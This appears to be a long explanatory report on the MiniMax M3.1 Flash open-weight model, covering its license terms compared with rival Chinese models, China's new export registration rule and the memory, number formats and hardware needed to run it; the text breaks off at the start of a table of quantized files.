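Which license is strictest depends on the business. A hosting company with $50 million in revenue, including $2 million from each model it serves, can't offer Kimi K3 without an agreement with Moonshot. Under the M3 wording, it can probably offer M3.1 Flash after sending an email and displaying the credit, assuming only revenue from that model counts. For the other three models, it only has to keep the license notice.

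A software company that does no hosting for others but builds a model into an accounting program earning $60 million a year would need prior authorization under MiniMax's license. Moonshot's license would require only the notice, because the program earns $5 million a month and the credit is required only above $20 million a month.

The K3 license also addresses several cases that MiniMax left unclear. It exempts services that only pass requests on to another company's servers, customers of Moonshot's certified hosting partners, and internal use. The internal-use exemption applies only if the company doesn't make the model's "outputs" available to third parties. Code that programmers write with K3 and ship to customers is an output, so a large software company may still have to display the name "Kimi K3" in its products.

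*免费的代价* ("The price of free"), an analysis on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, agrees that the M3 threshold counts revenue from the product or service, not from the whole company. It also calls MiniMax stricter than Moonshot on businesses below the threshold, because of the credit and the email. It describes the K3 threshold less precisely, as $20 million in hosting revenue, but the license text counts all of a company's revenue once it runs a hosting business of any size.

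All of these terms could change with the next model. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Moonshot's K2 license, from July 2025, required only a credit from very large products, and the K3 license added the requirement for a separate agreement. Moonshot has since released the weights of a newer model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and anyone who wants that model should read its own license file. Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 in November but was still withholding the weights on November 23.

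Brand and Lambert see a wider change in 2026, when the leading Chinese companies began adding restrictions again while Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0. Many Chinese companies had moved to MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025, following DeepSeek's switch from a custom license to MIT with its R1 model. The new restrictions tend to apply to the largest models. Zhipu uses a custom license for GLM-5.3 but MIT for the Flash version, and Alibaba uses a custom license for its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 but Apache 2.0 for the 27-billion-parameter version. If MiniMax did carry over the M3 terms, it is unusual in restricting a model that it calls "Flash".

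### The case for restrictions

The main argument for these terms is financial. TMTPost argues that when a company gives its weights away, the revenue goes to whoever owns the servers. By the middle of 2026, Chinese models handled more than 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but their makers did not earn a matching share of the revenue. Price wars at home had also cut their margins, and MiniMax gets about 60% of its revenue from abroad. A license threshold gives a company bargaining power. Moonshot is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from hosting its models. The K3 license doesn't include that percentage and only requires the cloud companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

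Revenue clearly matters to license terms, but the reported figures don't explain why one company chose MIT and another a threshold. TMTPost attributes the differences between licenses to how each company earns its money. Zhipu made 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of the year from its own platform and API, so it benefits when free copies lead developers to its service. Companies that depend on other hosts need to set conditions in advance. But Moonshot has the toughest terms for hosts, and TMTPost reports that it gets more than 70% of its revenue from its API. Zhipu also added a condition to its larger model.

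The second argument is that the terms give the developer control over hosting. Moonshot's do this most directly, since a host that wants certification has a reason to serve the model well. Zhipu checks security, and MiniMax can make demands only of hosts above its threshold.

Lee also argues that the alternative to such terms may be no weights at all. Outsiders can't easily test this, but a threshold may well be easier to defend inside a company than a license that lets Amazon host the model for free. For a hobbyist, weights with conditions on business use are much better than none.

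### The case against

Brand and Lambert object mainly to legal uncertainty. The GLM-5.3 license counts the revenue of a company's "affiliates" without defining the word. The Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines, so the two versions may not cover the same companies. A firm with a large investor might not know whether the investor's revenue counts. Brand and Lambert say they aren't legal experts, but neither are many of the people who choose a model, which supports their point. They also note that users have many other models to choose from, so a company may skip one with an odd license instead of paying a lawyer to read it.

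The uncertainty matters less when the threshold is very high. For a normal European company, noze concludes, GLM-5.3 works just like a model under the MIT License. But Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the $20 million threshold in the K3 license "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Fewer hosts should reach MiniMax's threshold, because less counts toward it.

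It is unclear how many users these terms drive away. Forkast counts 4.65 million downloads of DeepSeek V4-Flash and 2.78 million of Kimi K3, and blames K3's license for the gap. But far fewer people have a machine that can run K3, which takes up 1.56 terabytes, while DeepSeek's July version of V4-Flash takes up 167 gigabytes. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the MIT License and is much smaller than K3, had only 441,000 downloads about a week after its release. The counts cover different lengths of time and models of very different sizes, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of a license.

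Critics also object to the word "open". Willison calls Moonshot's modified K2 license "janky" but credits the company with consistently describing K3 as "open weight" and not "open source". MiniMax has been less careful. One user in *I was here!!!*, a discussion on K3's Hugging Face page, argued that a model isn't even open weights if larger companies need permission to serve it. K3 is open weights in the usual sense, since anyone can download the files. The complaint is stronger for H3, which MiniMax promoted as an open-weight model. Developers in four of the largest markets found out at the launch that they could download the weights but had no right to run them.

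## China's export registration rule and the release

On October 16, 2026, a week before MiniMax released the weights, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which requires companies to register certain AI technologies with the commerce ministry before exporting them. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had completed this registration for several models, probably including M3.1 Flash. The ministries also plan to require permits for some exports, but a company that publishes its model openly would get the permit automatically.

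### The announcement and the catalogue

China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) has asked for public comment on adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It also requires companies to register exports of these technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

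The July 2025 version of the catalogue has two parts, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated it. Nobody may export the prohibited technologies from China, but companies may export the restricted ones after a review regulated by other laws. Of the 40 new technologies, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to the ministry's questions and answers, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026). The prohibited group includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI.

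China controls dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, under a separate law. The two systems overlap only partly, according to the law firm Han Kun's guide *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026). An AI company that checks only the dual-use lists could therefore miss its duties under Announcement No. 48.

The rule had been in preparation for months. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about such controls. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026) suggests that the case of Manus also influenced the rule. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. A published list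 of controlled technologies lets the government set limits before a company moves or sells, instead of undoing a deal afterward.

### Which transactions count as exports

A company must register before it exports a listed technology in any of four ways:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property
- licensing technology from China for use abroad
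- a change that makes a foreign party the technology's owner or actual controller
- any other case in which the ministry explicitly asks for registration

The second case fits open weights best. MiniMax keeps its copyright in M3.1 Flash and, if it kept the M3 terms, licenses the model to people everywhere. It also published the files on an American website. A free license also counts, because the announcement refers to licensing for use abroad, not to sales.

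Foreign customers of MiniMax's API get the model's answers but never the weights. The ministry says the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. It says that API access, apps, websites and online software services don't count as exports of a large model, even if the model is on the restricted list. On that reading, MiniMax could start selling access on October 19 without registering, but had to consider the rule before it published the weights.

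Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants to use a restricted Chinese model. If the bank sends requests to the developer's API, no technology is exported. If the developer installs the model on the bank's servers, that is an export, and the developer would need a permit once the new catalogue is in force. If the developer puts the model on its own cloud servers in Germany, that is also an export, but the ministry considers the risk easier to control and says an automatic permit could apply.

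The ministry also exempts "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device but does not say how small a model has to be. A program on a phone presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether a 250-gigabyte checkpoint does, even if some enthusiasts can run a compressed copy at home.

### Whether M3.1 Flash is on the list

Announcement No. 48 applies only to some models. 荣 reports that the draft restricts large-model technology that meets any of three criteria: at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or performance in the global top ten. It also restricts models of any size if they were trained on China's "important data", and prohibits their export if they were trained on its "core data". Both categories concern national data security.

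| Draft criterion | Threshold | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 trillion | About 428 billion, so well below |
| Training calculations | 10<sup>26</sup> | Probably below |
| Performance | Global top ten | Unclear |
| Training data | Any use of "important data" | Unclear |

The entry for training calculations is an estimate. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. With 23 billion active parameters, MiniMax would have needed about 725 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers have usually reported using tens of trillions. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the work, such as the many practice answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, but the omitted work would have to be very large to bring the total to 10<sup>26</sup>.

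The performance criterion is the least predictable. The rule doesn't specify which ranking determines the top ten models, and different rankings often disagree. A model can also enter or leave the top ten because other companies release new models. A smaller model with good scores could therefore fall under the rule.

The draft has separate criteria for agent technology, which could matter for a company that promotes its model for agents. For example, it restricts tool-calling technology that supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time and combines three or more correctly at least 90% of the time. It also restricts planning technology that can break a task into 20 or more steps with sufficient accuracy. The criteria seem written for the software around a model, and 荣 expects them to affect agent products from companies such as Tencent and Moonshot. But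 much of an agent's skill at choosing tools comes from the weights, so a cautious lawyer might register the model as well.

Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registering is a small burden compared with the trouble a company could face for leaving out a listed model, so companies have good reason to register borderline cases. MiniMax's registration is therefore only weak evidence that M3.1 Flash meets any of the criteria, and it doesn't mean that the government ranked the model in the global top ten.

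### Registering now and getting a permit later

A company registers by filling in a form on the commerce ministry's website. It has to identify itself and the recipient, name the destination country or region, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the export. A company sending several technologies to one recipient at the same time can put them on one form. Otherwise it should generally file separately.

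The form was evidently designed for a deal between two companies. A public release has no single recipient or destination, and the developer may charge nothing. The announcement doesn't explain how to fill in those fields for open weights. MiniMax and DeepSeek, which also registered, must have found an answer the ministry accepted, but neither has explained it in the statements reported so far.

The announcement requires companies to register before export, but it doesn't mention a waiting period, an approval or grounds for refusal. As written, then, the rule requires companies to notify the ministry but not to get its permission. The ministry says it wants to learn what companies plan to export and to guard against risks. Because it learns of exports in advance, it could ask a company to wait. Few Chinese companies would ignore such a request, particularly when a permit system is on the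 way.

Once the revised catalogue takes effect, a company will need a permit to export a restricted technology and won't be able to get one for a prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, expects that companies can apply for permits without disrupting their overseas plans. Liu made this prediction in 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article is meant to reassure readers that China isn't closing its doors, so its publisher had little reason to discuss problems with permits, though it mentions that companies still want clearer instructions.

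### The proposed treatment of open source

The draft is more lenient toward open source than toward most other exports. The ministry would use automatic permits "and other facilitation measures" when companies open-source AI technology. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson describes this as essentially 即报即出, meaning a company can export the technology as soon as it declares it. Chinese companies would get similar treatment when they run their own data centers abroad, have chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards.

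The company still has to file for an automatic permit, and the ministry could later narrow the conditions. The permit also doesn't cover prohibited technologies, so a developer that trained a model on "core data" presumably couldn't avoid the ban by publishing the weights.

The ministry's list doesn't mention private licenses to a single foreign company, so a developer that keeps a restricted model secret and licenses it to one American firm would apparently need an ordinary permit. The permit is automatic if the developer publishes the weights for everyone, including that firm. This makes sense if the government wants Chinese models to spread and mainly worries about exclusive deals that leave foreign companies in control, though it may look backward as a way to keep technology in China.

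The announcement of the draft exempts technology that has "entered the public domain" through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means. The ministry seems to mean only that the technology is publicly available, not that it has no copyright owner. MiniMax still owns the copyright in its models. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also says that the draft exempts models that are already open-source and that future ones can get automatic permits.

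It is less certain that MiniMax's license counts as "open-sourcing" under the rule, because it restricts business and military use. 荣 thinks the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, although both have more than 2 trillion parameters and custom licenses. By that logic, the exemption depends on whether the weights are public, and M3.1 Flash should qualify. Chinese officials and companies also tend to call any model with downloadable weights open-source. Still, 荣's view is a journalist's interpretation of a draft, not a ruling by the ministry.

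The exemption covers only what is public. MiniMax has published the weights but may have unpublished training methods or data, and the open release would not exempt a sale of those to a foreign company.

### MiniMax's registration

At 23:49 Beijing time on October 22, 玉渊谭天 published the first report that MiniMax had registered. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeated it at 00:22 the next morning. MiniMax had therefore registered less than six and a half days after the ministry published the announcement.

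MiniMax confirmed the registration that evening. According to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the company told the exchange that it had completed the registration required to open-source and license abroad "certain recently released and expected to be released models". 南财智讯's *MINIMAX-W：完成若干模型开源及海外授权使用所需的技术出口登记手续* (2026) adds that MiniMax made the announcement voluntarily, so it wasn't responding to a specific disclosure requirement. A listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so the statement is better evidence than the anonymous information in the 玉渊谭天 article.

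None of these reports names M3.1 Flash, but it fits the description "recently released", since MiniMax had launched it four days earlier and published its weights that morning. MiniMax is unlikely to have registered a group of recent models and left out the one it was about to publish. The "expected" models may include the Pro version. Readers who need certainty can check whether the filing, on the Hong Kong exchange's website under stock code 00100, lists the models.

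If the registration included M3.1 Flash, it almost certainly came before the weights were available to download. 玉渊谭天 reported the registration before midnight, and the first news of the weights came the next morning. The order would be in doubt only if MiniMax filed for different models on different days and added M3.1 Flash later.

Some of the coverage makes the registration look more like an approval than it was. In the English translation in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". In the Chinese sentence, they went through the registration formalities and "completed" open-sourcing and overseas licensing, with no mention of the government granting any rights. Even "completed" is loose, because MiniMax apparently hadn't published M3.1 Flash yet. MiniMax gave the most precise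 account, which was that it had completed the formalities it needed for open-sourcing and licensing abroad.

MiniMax's shares rose more than 16% on October 23, according to 人民财讯's *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The exchange statement can't have caused the rise, because it came out that evening, after trading had ended. Investors may have reacted to the previous night's report, the release of the weights or something else.

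### After the comment period

The public could comment on the draft until November 15, and the announcement sets no date for the final catalogue. The duty to register remains until the ministries formally revise the catalogue and put it into effect, so a company planning a release should check whether they have done so.

The final catalogue could affect later MiniMax models. Under the draft, a Pro version in the global top ten would need a permit but would get it automatically if MiniMax published the weights. The ministries could still change the thresholds, limit automatic permits to smaller models or define open source more narrowly. If they made open releases difficult, MiniMax could keep selling access through its API, which the ministry doesn't treat as a technology export. Foreign users would therefore be more likely to lose access to the weights than to the API under a stricter rule.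 The thresholds could also loosen over time, since the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced.

People who have already downloaded M3.1 Flash face much less risk. The draft exempts public technology, and the duty to register falls on the exporter, not on users in other countries. Even if the final catalogue dropped the exemption, nobody could recall the files. The M3 license has no clause that ends a user's rights when Chinese export law changes. MiniMax might have to take down its download page, but people abroad could keep sharing their copies under the license.

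If MiniMax improves M3.1 Flash and publishes new weights, the improvements aren't public until the release, so MiniMax may have to register again or obtain a permit. The same could apply to a company in China that fine-tunes the model and publishes its version abroad. The original weights would be exempt, but the company would have to judge whether its own additions are on the list.

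## Memory and hardware needed for the official weights

The official weights of M3.1 Flash take up 250.1 gigabytes (GB), and a server needs about 39 GB more for every million tokens of context it keeps in memory. vLLM's launch instructions split the model across four GPUs. Four 288 GB GPUs have more than four times the memory that the weights take up, and most of the surplus holds users' contexts. Two of these GPUs would probably be enough for a small team.

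### Why every expert must be in memory

M3.1 Flash uses only a small share of its parameters for any one token, but the server can't predict which ones, because the model selects experts again in every layer. According to SemiAnalysis, M3 has 60 layers, and each of the last 57 contains 128 routed experts plus one shared expert that every token uses. The router in each of those layers picks 4 of the 128, so a token passes through 228 of M3's 7,296 routed experts.

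M3.1 Flash almost certainly has the same layout as M3. Tenstorrent describes it as having ordinary dense networks in only the first three layers, as M3 does, and memory figures calculated from M3's dimensions match those published for M3.1 Flash almost exactly.

A busy server uses most of the experts at every step. Suppose 64 users are each waiting for a token, and the routers spread the tokens evenly. The chance that none of the 64 tokens goes to a particular expert is (31/32)<sup>64</sup>, or about 13%, so each step uses about 87% of the experts. Real routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, which lowers the share, but a server would still gain little by keeping the rest on disk.

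Serving a single user requires far fewer experts per step, but reading them from disk is still too slow. The routed experts for one token take up about 7.3 GB, and a fast consumer SSD reads roughly 7 GB per second, so fetching them all would take about a second per token. Ordinary RAM is much faster, so people with home machines often keep part of the model there.

### The two number formats

MiniMax stores the routed experts in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, and most of the rest in MXFP8, an 8-bit format.

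In NVFP4, the 16 possible patterns stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same numbers with a minus sign. Weights are usually much smaller than 1, so each block of 16 weights has a scale factor, and the chip multiplies the stored numbers by it to recover the weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03 and the scale factor is 0.005, that weight is stored as 6, the largest number available. Another weight in the block, 0.011, works out to 2.2 and is stored as 2, the nearest available number, so the chip reads it back as 0.010.

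NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Hugging Face's *MiniMax-M3-NVFP4* (2026), the page for a 4-bit copy of M3, also lists a 32-bit scale factor, which covers so many weights that it adds almost nothing to the size.

MXFP8 works the same way with larger blocks. Each value has 8 bits, and 32 values share an 8-bit scale factor, which averages 8.25 bits per value. Eight bits allow 256 patterns, so the rounding is much finer.

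### What makes up the 250 gigabytes

If MiniMax had stored all 428 billion parameters in NVFP4, they would take up 428 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 241 GB. The checkpoint is 9 GB larger because some parts use more bits per parameter. According to Tenstorrent, MiniMax used MXFP8 for the attention weights, the indexer, the shared experts and the dense networks.

Each expert in M3 consists of three 6,144 by 3,072 matrices, or about 56.6 million weights. The 7,296 routed experts therefore have 413.1 billion weights in total, slightly fewer than the 418 billion estimated from the model's rounded totals.

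| Part of the model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 413.1 billion | 4.5 (NVFP4) | 232.4 GB |
| Attention, indexer, shared experts, dense networks | 10.5 billion | 8.25 (MXFP8) | 10.9 GB |
| Token tables, image encoder and other small parts | 3.4 billion | 16 (assumed) | 6.7 GB |
| Total | 427.0 billion | | 250.0 GB |

The total is within 0.1 GB of the size that vLLM reports. The 16 bits in the third row are an assumption, but a reasonable one, since developers often leave these parts unquantized and the resulting total is so close to vLLM's figure. That figure probably excludes the DSpark draft model, which would add more than the small difference between the two. Unsloth warns that DSpark needs additional memory.

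These sizes are in decimal gigabytes. Some monitoring tools use gibibytes (GiB), a larger binary unit, and show the same checkpoint as 232.9 GiB. The smaller number doesn't necessarily mean that the download is incomplete.

### Memory for the context

The weights take up the same space however many people use the model, but the KV cache grows with every token of every user's context.

To generate a token, the model uses information from earlier ones. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information passed on to them. The server stores both in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token.

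M3 has 64 attention heads, which look at the context in parallel, but they share 4 sets of keys and values. This design, grouped-query attention, makes the cache one sixteenth as large as it would be if each head had its own set. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so the cache for one token contains:

60 layers × 4 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) = 61,440 numbers

At 4.5 bits per value, the cached keys and values for each token take up 34,560 bytes, exactly the figure in vLLM's launch post. The post also confirms that each layer stores 4 sets of keys and values, with 128 dimensions each. The layer count of 60 comes from M3's settings, and since the result matches to the byte, M3.1 Flash must also have 60 layers. The cache for a context of 1 million tokens needs 34.6 GB.

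The indexer, which decides which blocks of the context the model reads in full, stores one extra key of 128 numbers per token in each layer. In NVFP4 each key takes 72 bytes, or 4,320 bytes per token over 60 layers. The ordinary keys and values account for all of vLLM's figure, so it doesn't include the indexer's keys. Adding them brings the total to 38,880 bytes per token, or 38.9 GB per million tokens.

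Most contexts are much shorter. A programming session of 100,000 tokens needs about 3.9 GB of cache, and a short chat of 5,000 tokens needs about 0.2 GB. The cache is almost negligible for a single user with modest inputs, but a company that serves hundreds of long sessions may need more memory for the cache than for the weights.

### Sparse attention in every layer

M3 used sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, and M3.1 Flash uses it in all 60. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the same count for M3. The change reduces reading and calculation, but it doesn't shrink the KV cache. The server has to keep every block because one that the model skips for one token may be among the 16 best for the next. Converting the other three layers added about 216 bytes of memory per token, because each now needs index keys.

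*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the selection of blocks works. The 64 heads form 4 groups, one for each set of keys and values. For each group, the indexer scores the current token against the index key of every earlier token. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it, so one highly relevant token is enough to get its block selected, even if the other 127 are useless. Each group picks its own 16 blocks, so one group can read a function's definition while another reads an error message hundreds of thousands of tokens later.

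With M3's dimensions, the paper's formulas give these amounts of calculation for a context of N tokens in one layer:

- full attention: 16,384 × N<sup>2</sup>
- sparse attention: 512 × N<sup>2</sup> for the indexer, plus about 67 million × N for the selected blocks

At 1,048,576 tokens, sparse attention needs 28.4 times less calculation, the same reduction Lai and colleagues report for 1 million tokens. At 32,768 tokens the factor is only 6.4, because reading 16 blocks is then a much larger share of the work. At 2,048 tokens or fewer, sparse attention has no blocks to skip, so the indexer adds calculation without saving any.

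Memory traffic explains why MiniMax also made M3's three remaining full-attention layers sparse. When M3 generates one token at the end of a 1-million-token context with an 8-bit cache, each full-attention layer reads the keys and values of all the tokens, about 1 GB. Each sparse layer reads about 0.13 GB, nearly all of it index keys. The three full-attention layers read 3.1 GB in total and the 57 sparse layers read 7.4 GB, so 5% of the layers account for 29% of the traffic. With all 60 layers sparse and the whole cache in 4-bit numbers, M3.1 Flash reads about 4.4 GB per token instead of 10.5 GB.

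The indexer could skip something important. Lai and colleagues tested this by training a 109-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens and comparing it with one that used full attention. The two did about equally well on benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method works, although most of the researchers work for MiniMax. The comparison doesn't show whether converting the last three layers made M3.1 Flash less accurate.

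The usual training signal depends on small adjustments, so it can't pass through the indexer's all-or-nothing choice of the top 16 blocks. The researchers instead trained the indexer to imitate the main attention by giving high scores to the tokens that the main attention weights most. To convert a model that already uses full attention, they let it keep reading everything while the new indexer learns, and only then switch to the selected blocks. MiniMax probably converted the three remaining layers this way.

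### Training for 4-bit numbers

The other change from M3 is quantization-aware training. In the usual form of this method, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits whenever the model makes a prediction during training, but applies the corrections to a more precise copy.

Unsloth reports that MiniMax did this for the attention and the routed experts. According to 凤凰网科技, the routed experts use 4 bits for both the weights and the numbers passing through them, while the shared experts are exempt. It also reports that the keys and values in attention went from 8 bits to 4, but the queries, the numbers with which the current token searches the context, remain at 8 bits. The server uses queries once and discards them, so shrinking them would save hardly any memory.

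The M3.1 Flash checkpoint is 44.6% smaller than the 8-bit version of M3, according to vLLM, but that figure overstates the advance because a 4-bit copy of M3 already existed by June 12. That copy took up about 256 GB, according to Hugging Face, only 6 GB more than M3.1 Flash. Its maker rounded the experts after training and left the attention weights at 16 bits.

MiniMax trained M3.1 Flash to work with 4-bit experts and a 4-bit cache. Tenstorrent writes that M3.1 Flash matches or exceeds the unquantized M3 in capability. This may well be true, but M3.1 Flash is also newer and better trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rounding. Isolating it would require a 16-bit copy of M3.1 Flash, but Unsloth treats the 4-bit files as the original, which suggests that no such copy is available.

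The reduction in cache size is more clearly new. M3's cache used 16 bits per number by default, which took about 123 GB per million tokens, excluding the index keys. vLLM's recipe for M3 offered an optional 8-bit cache, described there as lossless in tests, which takes 61 GB. M3.1 Flash needs 35 GB.

凤凰网科技 mentions a third improvement, which distributes electrical power among the chips so that they can keep working at high speed. It doesn't affect how much memory the model needs.

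### The four-GPU setups

vLLM's commands for NVIDIA and AMD chips use tensor parallelism, in which each of the four GPUs holds a quarter of every layer and all four work on every token together. This suits the model well because it has four sets of keys and values, so each GPU can store one.

The instructions cover NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin generations and AMD's MI350 series. The B300, the larger Blackwell GPU, has 288 GB of memory (vLLM, 2026), as do AMD's MI350X and MI355X. The software needs some of this as working space, so the estimates below assume that the weights and caches can use 90%, or about 259 GB per GPU.

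On four B300s, the weights take 62.5 GB per GPU and leave about 197 GB for caches. All 4 groups of heads share the same index keys, so the GPUs can't divide them by group. If each GPU keeps a full copy of the keys, the server has room for about 15 million tokens, enough for 15 users with 1 million tokens each or about 150 users with 100,000 each. If the GPUs divide the index keys by position in the context, the total rises to about 20 million. These are upper limits, because the draft model and its cache also need space.

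The AMD command has an extra setting that specifies MXFP8 for the experts. If the setting makes vLLM convert the stored experts on loading, they grow from 232 GB to 426 GB, and much of the advantage of the 4-bit checkpoint is lost. If it only affects the calculations, they stay at 232 GB.

| Four GPUs with 288 GB each | Weights per GPU | Left for caches per GPU | Total context, with an index copy on each GPU |
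|---|---|---|---|
| Experts stay in NVFP4 | 62.5 GB | 197 GB | About 15 million tokens |
| Experts converted to MXFP8 | 111 GB | 148 GB | About 11 million tokens |

The model fits comfortably either way. A company that wants to buy AMD servers for many simultaneous users should first load the model on a rented one and measure how much memory the weights occupy.

The AMD command keeps the cache in NVFP4. Blanco reports that vLLM's code for AMD uses a small lookup table to translate the 4-bit numbers as the chip reads them. On Blackwell, vLLM converts them to 8 bits with a new instruction. So a chip can benefit from a 4-bit cache without calculating in 4 bits, as long as it can unpack the numbers quickly.

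Both commands set the 4-bit cache and the 4-bit index keys separately, so someone who copies only part of a command could end up with a larger cache and room for fewer users.

### How many users fit

vLLM also gives a capacity figure for a different arrangement of four B300s. Each GPU has its own copy of the attention layers and handles its own users, but holds only a quarter of the experts and sends tokens to the other GPUs when they need the rest. With 256K-token contexts, the server has room for 76 users at once, compared with 28 for M3 with an 8-bit cache.

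This result follows from the memory figures above. Each GPU holds a quarter of the routed experts, which takes up 58 GB, and a full copy of the remaining parts, which takes up about 18 GB. With 76 users on four GPUs, each GPU handles 19. A 256K-token context needs 10.2 GB including the index keys, so 19 of them need 194 GB. The total per GPU is about 270 GB of the 288 available. A twentieth user on a GPU would bring its total to 280 GB, which leaves too little working space.

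The smaller weights and the smaller cache both contribute to the increase. On the same assumptions, M3 would have room for about 40 users with the smaller weights alone and about 52 with the smaller cache alone. The cache matters more here because the contexts are so long. With short contexts, the server would reach the limit of its computing speed long before it ran out of memory.

### The smallest server that could work

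The four GPUs that vLLM suggests are not a minimum. The 250.1 GB checkpoint fits on a single B300, but with 90% of the memory usable, only 9 GB would remain for everything else. That might be enough for one user with a moderate context, but any unexpected demand for memory would crash the server.

Two B300s are a realistic minimum and would have room for about 6 million tokens of context after loading the weights. A team of 20 programmers, each with a 100,000-token session, would need only a third of that. Hugging Face's page for the 4-bit copy of M3, which is slightly larger, recommends the same setup and describes the space left for the cache as huge. Four GPUs mainly add speed and room for more users. An organization that already owns an eight-GPU server could run two independent copies of the model on it, with four GPUs each.

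Smaller servers are more practical for M3.1 Flash than they were for M3. In June, vLLM (2026) published an example command for the 8-bit version of M3 that used eight GPUs.

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory between them, easily enough for the weights, but they belong to NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, which can't calculate in 4 bits. vLLM's announcement covers only Blackwell and newer NVIDIA chips, so the published command may not work on H100s. Their owners may have to wait for other code or use a converted copy.

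### Other chips

The eight Chinese chip makers among MiniMax's launch-day partners are Huawei with its Ascend chips, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Biren, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX.

It is unclear how many of their chips could run the model on the first day. 杨 is as cautious as 刘, writing only that MiniMax and the companies were "jointly advancing" first-day support, which could mean anything from a finished product to an early test.

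The evidence is much stronger for some chips than for others:

| Chips | Evidence of support |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | vLLM's command, software package and test results |
| NVIDIA Rubin | vLLM's dedicated code and test results |
| AMD MI350 series | vLLM's command, software package and test results |
| Tenstorrent Galaxy | Tenstorrent's own hosted service |
| Huawei Ascend and the other seven Chinese makes | MiniMax's announcement; FlagOS support for several makes, according to TechNode |

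Tenstorrent runs M3.1 Flash on a large cluster of its Galaxy systems, which is good evidence that the model works on its chips, but customers can't necessarily copy the setup. Each system has 1 terabyte of memory, enough to hold the weights four times over, but Tenstorrent uses separate systems for reading prompts and writing answers so that one user's long prompt doesn't delay another user's answer. It also keeps older contexts on SSDs. SSDs work better for contexts than for experts because the server loads a context only when its user returns, but needs different experts for every token.

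The Chinese chip makers may well have working versions. FlagOS had already published a copy of M3 for Hygon chips, and the new model has nearly the same structure. MiniMax also had a commercial reason to do this work, since many Chinese customers can't easily buy NVIDIA's best chips. But a buyer can't learn from an announcement how many chips the model needs, and that depends heavily on the number format. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own format, and a chip whose software can't read it needs a converted copy of the weights. The weights would take about 444 GB in MXFP8 and about 854 GB in 16 bits.

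The number format can greatly change how many chips a server needs. On chips with 64 GB of memory, such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, and again assuming that 90% is usable, the weights alone would need at least 5 chips in NVFP4, 8 in an 8-bit format and 15 in a 16-bit format. A standard server with eight such chips would have ample room for caches with the NVFP4 weights, but only about 17 GB with the 8-bit weights, and it would be far too small for the 16-bit weights. Before ordering hardware, a buyer should ask the chip maker which format its version of the model uses for the weights and for the cache, and how many chips it used at what context length.

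## Quantized versions for smaller machines

A quantized copy of M3.1 Flash can also run on a workstation or a large desktop computer, but more slowly. Unsloth offers eight such copies, from 129.4 GB to 259.1 GB. The two largest choose nearly the same tokens as the official model. The smallest chooses a different token about one time in ten, and Unsloth estimates that it still needs slightly more memory than a 128 GB machine has.

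### Unsloth's GGUF files

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on personal computers. It can run a model on an ordinary processor, a graphics card, or both together. The table lists the file sizes and memory estimates from Unsloth's guide, along with the average number of bits per parameter, which is the file size in bits divided by the model's 428 billion parameters.

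| File | Label | Download size | Average bits per parameter | Memory to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
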